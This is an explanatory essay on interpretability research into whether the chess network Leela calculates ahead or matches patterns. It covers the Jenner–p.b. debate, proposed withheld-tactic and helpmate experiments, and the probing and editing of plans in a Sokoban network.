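Jenner replied that pattern recognition and look-ahead are the ends of a continuum. A network could learn the g6 sacrifice only for those exact squares. Or it could use the same mechanism for the mirror image, where the king is on a8 and b8 is covered. More generally, it could learn that the pawn on h7 cannot safely capture on g6, which would also help it judge captures there by pieces other than a knight. Jenner thinks further steps like these could fill the whole range from simple patterns to very general algorithms.

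He places Leela somewhere in the middle. He agrees that it probably does not run the kind of general procedure p.b. describes, at least in the broadest sense. But he thinks some of the evidence suggests that Leela uses the same mechanisms to consider future moves across many different positions. He bases this mainly on the attention heads and, with less confidence, on the probe.

p.b. accepted that Leela has general components, such as circuits that compute whether a piece can reach a square, but denied that they amount to look-ahead. Suppose no training position ever contained a piece that could block the rook's mate on h4. A circuit that computes the bishop's route from d2 to h6 would then be no help to a pattern recogniser, because nothing has taught it that this route matters to the sacrifice. A network that looks ahead would play through the moves and find that the bishop stops the mate.

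This puzzle is a demanding case because White's knight on f4 blocks the bishop's path from d2 to h6. The network would have to take into account a route that opens only after the knight moves away.

Jenner answered that success on unseen cases is also a matter of degree. Suppose the training data include a bishop dropping back to h6 to stop a rook mate on h4. The network might then handle any of these increasingly broad cases:

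- only that exact block;
- blocks against rook mates anywhere on the h-column;
- blocks against rook mates anywhere on the board;
- blocks against mates by a bishop as well;
- blocks when a rook traps the enemy queen instead of the king.

At the far end, Jenner imagines a policy whose success depends only on how difficult a position is, for instance the number of possible moves and the depth of the line. He does not expect any real player to reach that point, and notes that people don't.

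Even the broadest case on the list is still pattern recognition, according to p.b. Look-ahead gives near certainty about mating combinations the player has never seen, and almost every deep combination is new because so many are possible. p.b. compares this with human play, where people recognise some multi-move tactics at a glance. In a fast game, p.b. would play the knight sacrifice instantly after checking that its conditions hold. Calculating is a separate activity that takes effort, because the player has to picture how the position changes one move at a time.

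Despite their long exchange, the two partly agree. Neither thinks Leela runs a general search procedure in its purest form, and both accept that it has reusable circuits. p.b. also says the objection doesn't require a sharp boundary. It only requires that some region of the continuum is clearly pattern recognition and would still produce the published results.

Jenner's team and p.b. disagree partly about what "look-ahead" means. A well-organised pattern recogniser could meet the team's definition, whereas p.b. requires the network to go through the resulting positions. The rest of their disagreement is empirical and concerns how far Leela's mechanisms extend to tactics outside its training. The interventions used familiar kinds of puzzle and did not measure this.

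Mészáros and colleagues conclude that their chess transformer captures more of the game's structure than statistical pattern matching alone would suggest, but adapts its strategy only partly to new variants. This is consistent with a position in the middle of Jenner's continuum, but their tests withheld sets of pieces rather than tactics, so p.b.'s question remains open.

### The same pattern at different distances

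Cruz found that the same patterns of target squares, which he calls "time-insensitive", matter at different points in a line. This is some evidence of how widely Leela reuses its mechanisms.

This is evidence against the narrowest version of p.b.'s account, in which the network learns each tactic separately, and for Jenner's claim of a shared mechanism.

Other results in the same study fit p.b.'s view better. Which heads matter depends on the order of captures and on whether the line ends in mate. A procedure that simply played out moves would have less need for such distinctions, although a trained network might still implement one procedure through several specialised routes. Cruz describes what the network has learned as general pattern-matching mechanisms, but says he cannot tell whether the behaviour is "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching". He suggests testing positions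 absent from the training data and chess variants with slightly different rules.

### A bag of heuristics

p.b.'s account is a chess version of a wider view that researchers call the "bag of heuristics". On this view, a neural network is a large collection of simple rules, with many in every layer, and later rules use the outputs of earlier ones. Jenner and colleagues themselves cite evidence for it. Networks with a residual stream tend to add together the results of many shallow circuits and to improve their predictions a little at each layer. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikankin and others in which language models did arithmetic with an ensemble of heuristics instead of a general method.

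In its loosest form, the view predicts nothing. Any computation breaks down into simple steps, including Monte Carlo tree search, so finding simple rules in a network cannot count against look-ahead. To make predictions, the view has to limit how the rules combine or how widely they apply. If each rule covers a narrow kind of position, three things should follow:

- Success should depend on how often a tactic occurred in training more than on how many moves it takes to work out.
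- Leaving a tactic out of training should damage that tactic and few others.
- Details that have no bearing on a winning line should often change the network's choice.

Leela's newer network BT4 undervalued a mate in one until the experimenters removed an unrelated pawn. This matches the last prediction, but it is a single position. Nobody has tested the other two predictions on Leela. Testing the first would require counting how often each tactic appeared in the training games and comparing common long tactics with rare short ones.

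Sandmann and colleagues also describe a puzzle that resembles the running example from Black's side. Black sacrifices a knight on g3, the h-pawn captures it, and Black mates on h6. They read off the network's preferred move at successive stages. The network first prefers queen moves, then captures in the early layers, checks by layer 9, and a quiet rook move at layer 12. It ranks the correct sacrifice first only in the final output. They interpret this as a series of chess heuristics of increasing complexity, which is what a bag of heuristics would produce. But, as with their other layer-by-layer readings, the network could be calculating elsewhere on the board.

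In a later exchange with Jenner, p.b. also argued that a pattern recogniser improves by storing more knowledge, while a search algorithm can manage with less. A network moving from pattern recognition to search should therefore reach a turning point after which it discards much of what it has stored. Small networks trained on toy tasks do something similar in "grokking", when they suddenly begin to solve unseen examples long after mastering the training set. p.b. doubts that Leela has reached such a turning point.

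Jenner agrees that most of Leela's parameters probably store knowledge and patterns, but he sees no such turning point on his own scale, which runs from a table of memorised answers to tree search without heuristics. So counting the heuristics in the network would not settle their dispute. Finding out whether a small set of heuristics handles new combinations would be more useful.

### Withholding one tactic

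p.b.'s thought experiment about a missing type of mate targets this directly. A network learns to predict both moves and forced mates, but the experimenter leaves one tactic, or motif, out of the mate examples only. In p.b.'s view, the network should still recognise those mates if it looks ahead, but not if it relies on patterns.

p.b. expects the network to recognise few or none of the withheld mates. Jenner's forecast depends on the details. For a narrow motif he expects the mate prediction to succeed. For a broad one, such as all mates on the back row, he is much less sure, though success still seems plausible to him if both predictions come from simple output heads on the same network. The less computation the two predictions share, the less likely he thinks success is.

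| Result for the withheld motif | Explanation it favours | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| the network misses the mates | learned patterns | it may work out the line for the move prediction without passing the result to the mate prediction |
| it recognises the mates | look-ahead | the mate prediction may respond to general signs of a winning attack, learned from other motifs |
| it recognises them only when the motif is narrow | something between the two | similar motifs still in the training data may have filled the gap |

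A set of near-identical positions would help test whether the network responds only to general signs of attack, such as an exposed king. In one position, the knight sacrifice leads to mate, but in another, a bishop on d2 can return to h6 and stop it. A network that responds only to the exposed king would predict mate in both, while one that follows the line would predict it only in the first. The experimenter would also have to keep other examples of a piece dropping back to block a mate out of the training data, since the network could learn the exception from them.

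Deciding what to remove is difficult. After the knight and pawn have moved, the rook's mate is one move away. Positions like that have to stay in the mate examples, because a network that looks ahead must be able to assess the position where the line ends. But they look much like the position where the line begins, so the network might reuse its answer from them instead of looking ahead.

Leela's design suits the experiment fairly well because its policy and value heads learn from different targets. Researchers could train a new copy and leave out the value target whenever the motif appears. Some information would still leak through the policy target, since a search giving nearly all its visits to one move is evidence that the move is decisive. p.b.'s test with composed problems did not control which motifs the value head learned from.

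### Retraining on helpmates

p.b.'s other proposal was to see how well Leela learns helpmates, in which both sides cooperate. Quick learning would be hard to interpret, because Leela's existing circuits for how pieces move, which squares they guard and what a checkmate looks like all help with the new task.

An untrained network would therefore be a poor baseline. A fairer baseline would have the same basic knowledge but less look-ahead, such as a copy of Leela with the links out of the 3rd-move target square permanently cut.

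Slow learning would be equally hard to interpret. In his post, Jenner writes that any search inside Leela would be specific to chess and full of heuristics, and might not represent the goal of winning separately. He thinks it quite unlikely that one could give it a new goal. The assumption that the opponent resists could be built into every step of the search, so a network that really looks ahead in ordinary chess would still have to relearn much of how it does so for helpmates.

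Patching the network before and after finetuning would give more information than the speed of learning alone. If Leela learned to solve helpmates after a little training, and the same heads carried information back from the squares of future moves in the helpmates, the network would be applying an existing mechanism to a new task. If it solved them through unrelated heads, fast learning would provide little evidence about look-ahead.

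### What researchers know about the Sokoban network

In Sokoban, researchers have gone further towards explaining how a network obtains information about future moves. The network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, performs several rounds of computation, called ticks, before each action.

Bush and colleagues first showed that the network's plans can be read from its activations. For each square, they trained a linear probe to predict whether a box would later leave the square and in which direction, and another to predict how the player would arrive there. Each probe had only 160 parameters and used the activations of a single square. The probes did far better than ones trained on the board itself. Combined across all squares, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

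The team then edited these plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. To change the plan, they added the vector w that a probe uses for one of its answers to the activations g of a square:

g′ = g + w

They added the vector for "never" on the short route and, at the start of the long route, the vector for the direction leading into it. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the whole level by the long route. Edits to the player's path succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random vectors of similar size. Edits to a box's path succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

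These edits go further than the damage done in the Leela experiments, because they made the network carry out a different plan that the experimenters had picked. This makes it much harder to argue that the activations only represent conditions that the chosen move happens to depend on. Jenner's team had no such result for Leela.

The missing result is weak evidence that Leela has no plan, because probes can be poor tools for editing plans. In their study of path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues compared probe edits with direct edits to the activations that store the routes. For the player's movements, the probe edits changed the next action as intended in 20.7% of cases and the direct edits in 53.2%. The probes also gave weight to activations that only correlate with the plan.

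The plans are also strikingly long. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) that a probe could predict at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. Comparing those 50 steps with Leela's few moves somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Sokoban has no opponent and a single push of a box may take many steps to prepare.

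The path-channel study comes closest to answering p.b.'s question about how the information got there. Taufeeque and colleagues call the connections that extend a route square by square part of a transition model, a representation of how each action changes the situation. The network trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when they multiplied the strength of these connections by 1.4. Memorised routes from small boards would not explain this result.

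Each connection is a very simple rule, so the Sokoban network also fits the loose form of the bag-of-heuristics view. It is a planner because it applies a small set of rules repeatedly to build routes that were new to it. Even so, it may not search in the full sense. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. They could not find a representation of each plan's value. In the later study, the winning route is often the one that connects to its target first.

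### Where Leela falls short, and why depth matters

| Evidence | Sokoban network | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| probes read future moves | yes, up to about 50 steps ahead | yes, strongly for the 3rd move and barely for the 7th |
| damaging this information harms the choice of move | yes | yes, in selected puzzles |
| editing the plan produces a chosen alternative | yes | no published result |
| researchers can explain how the network extends a plan | in part | no |
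| extra computation improves the plan | yes | not testable in a single pass |

Leela's piece-movement heads are the closest thing it has to a transition model, but no experiment has shown that Leela builds a representation of the position after a move. Jenner writes that his team's first idea was to probe for future positions. They found this difficult partly because the result depends on how one describes the position, and because a network might represent one likely future, several, or a different one for each candidate move.

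Experiments with "thinking steps" show the gains from extra computation by giving the Sokoban network the same board several times before it may act. Bush and colleagues gave it five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, and its plans became steadily more accurate. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. Without these added steps, the network also gets extra computation by walking in circles, mostly at the start of a level. Forcing it to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles.

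This test does not work on Leela, because a second run on the same position gives the same answer. The important difference is that the Sokoban network reuses the same three layers and carries the results forward, so a rule that extends a route by one step can work for a route of any length. Leela has different weights in every layer, so it would have to learn such a rule several times over, and it runs out of layers after a fixed number of steps. The amount of computation per move does not explain the difference, since the Sokoban network applies only nine layers in sequence before each action and Leela applies 15.

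Leela could therefore fail p.b.'s standard on a deep, unseen combination either because it lacks a general procedure or because its procedure needs more layers than the network has. A fair test would use unseen combinations with lines of three or five moves, where the patching experiments already show effects.

Fixed depth does not rule out planning. Bush and colleagues also studied a Sokoban network that runs each layer only once, as did Taufeeque and colleagues, and both groups report evidence that it represents and uses a plan. Leela could do the same over short distances. In the comments on Jenner's post, gwern asked whether a chess network that reused the same weights from layer to layer would learn to examine more lines. Such a network would also make the missing test possible. Researchers could run its layers a few more times on the same position and see whether it begins to solve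 longer combinations, and whether the later moves of those combinations become readable as it does.
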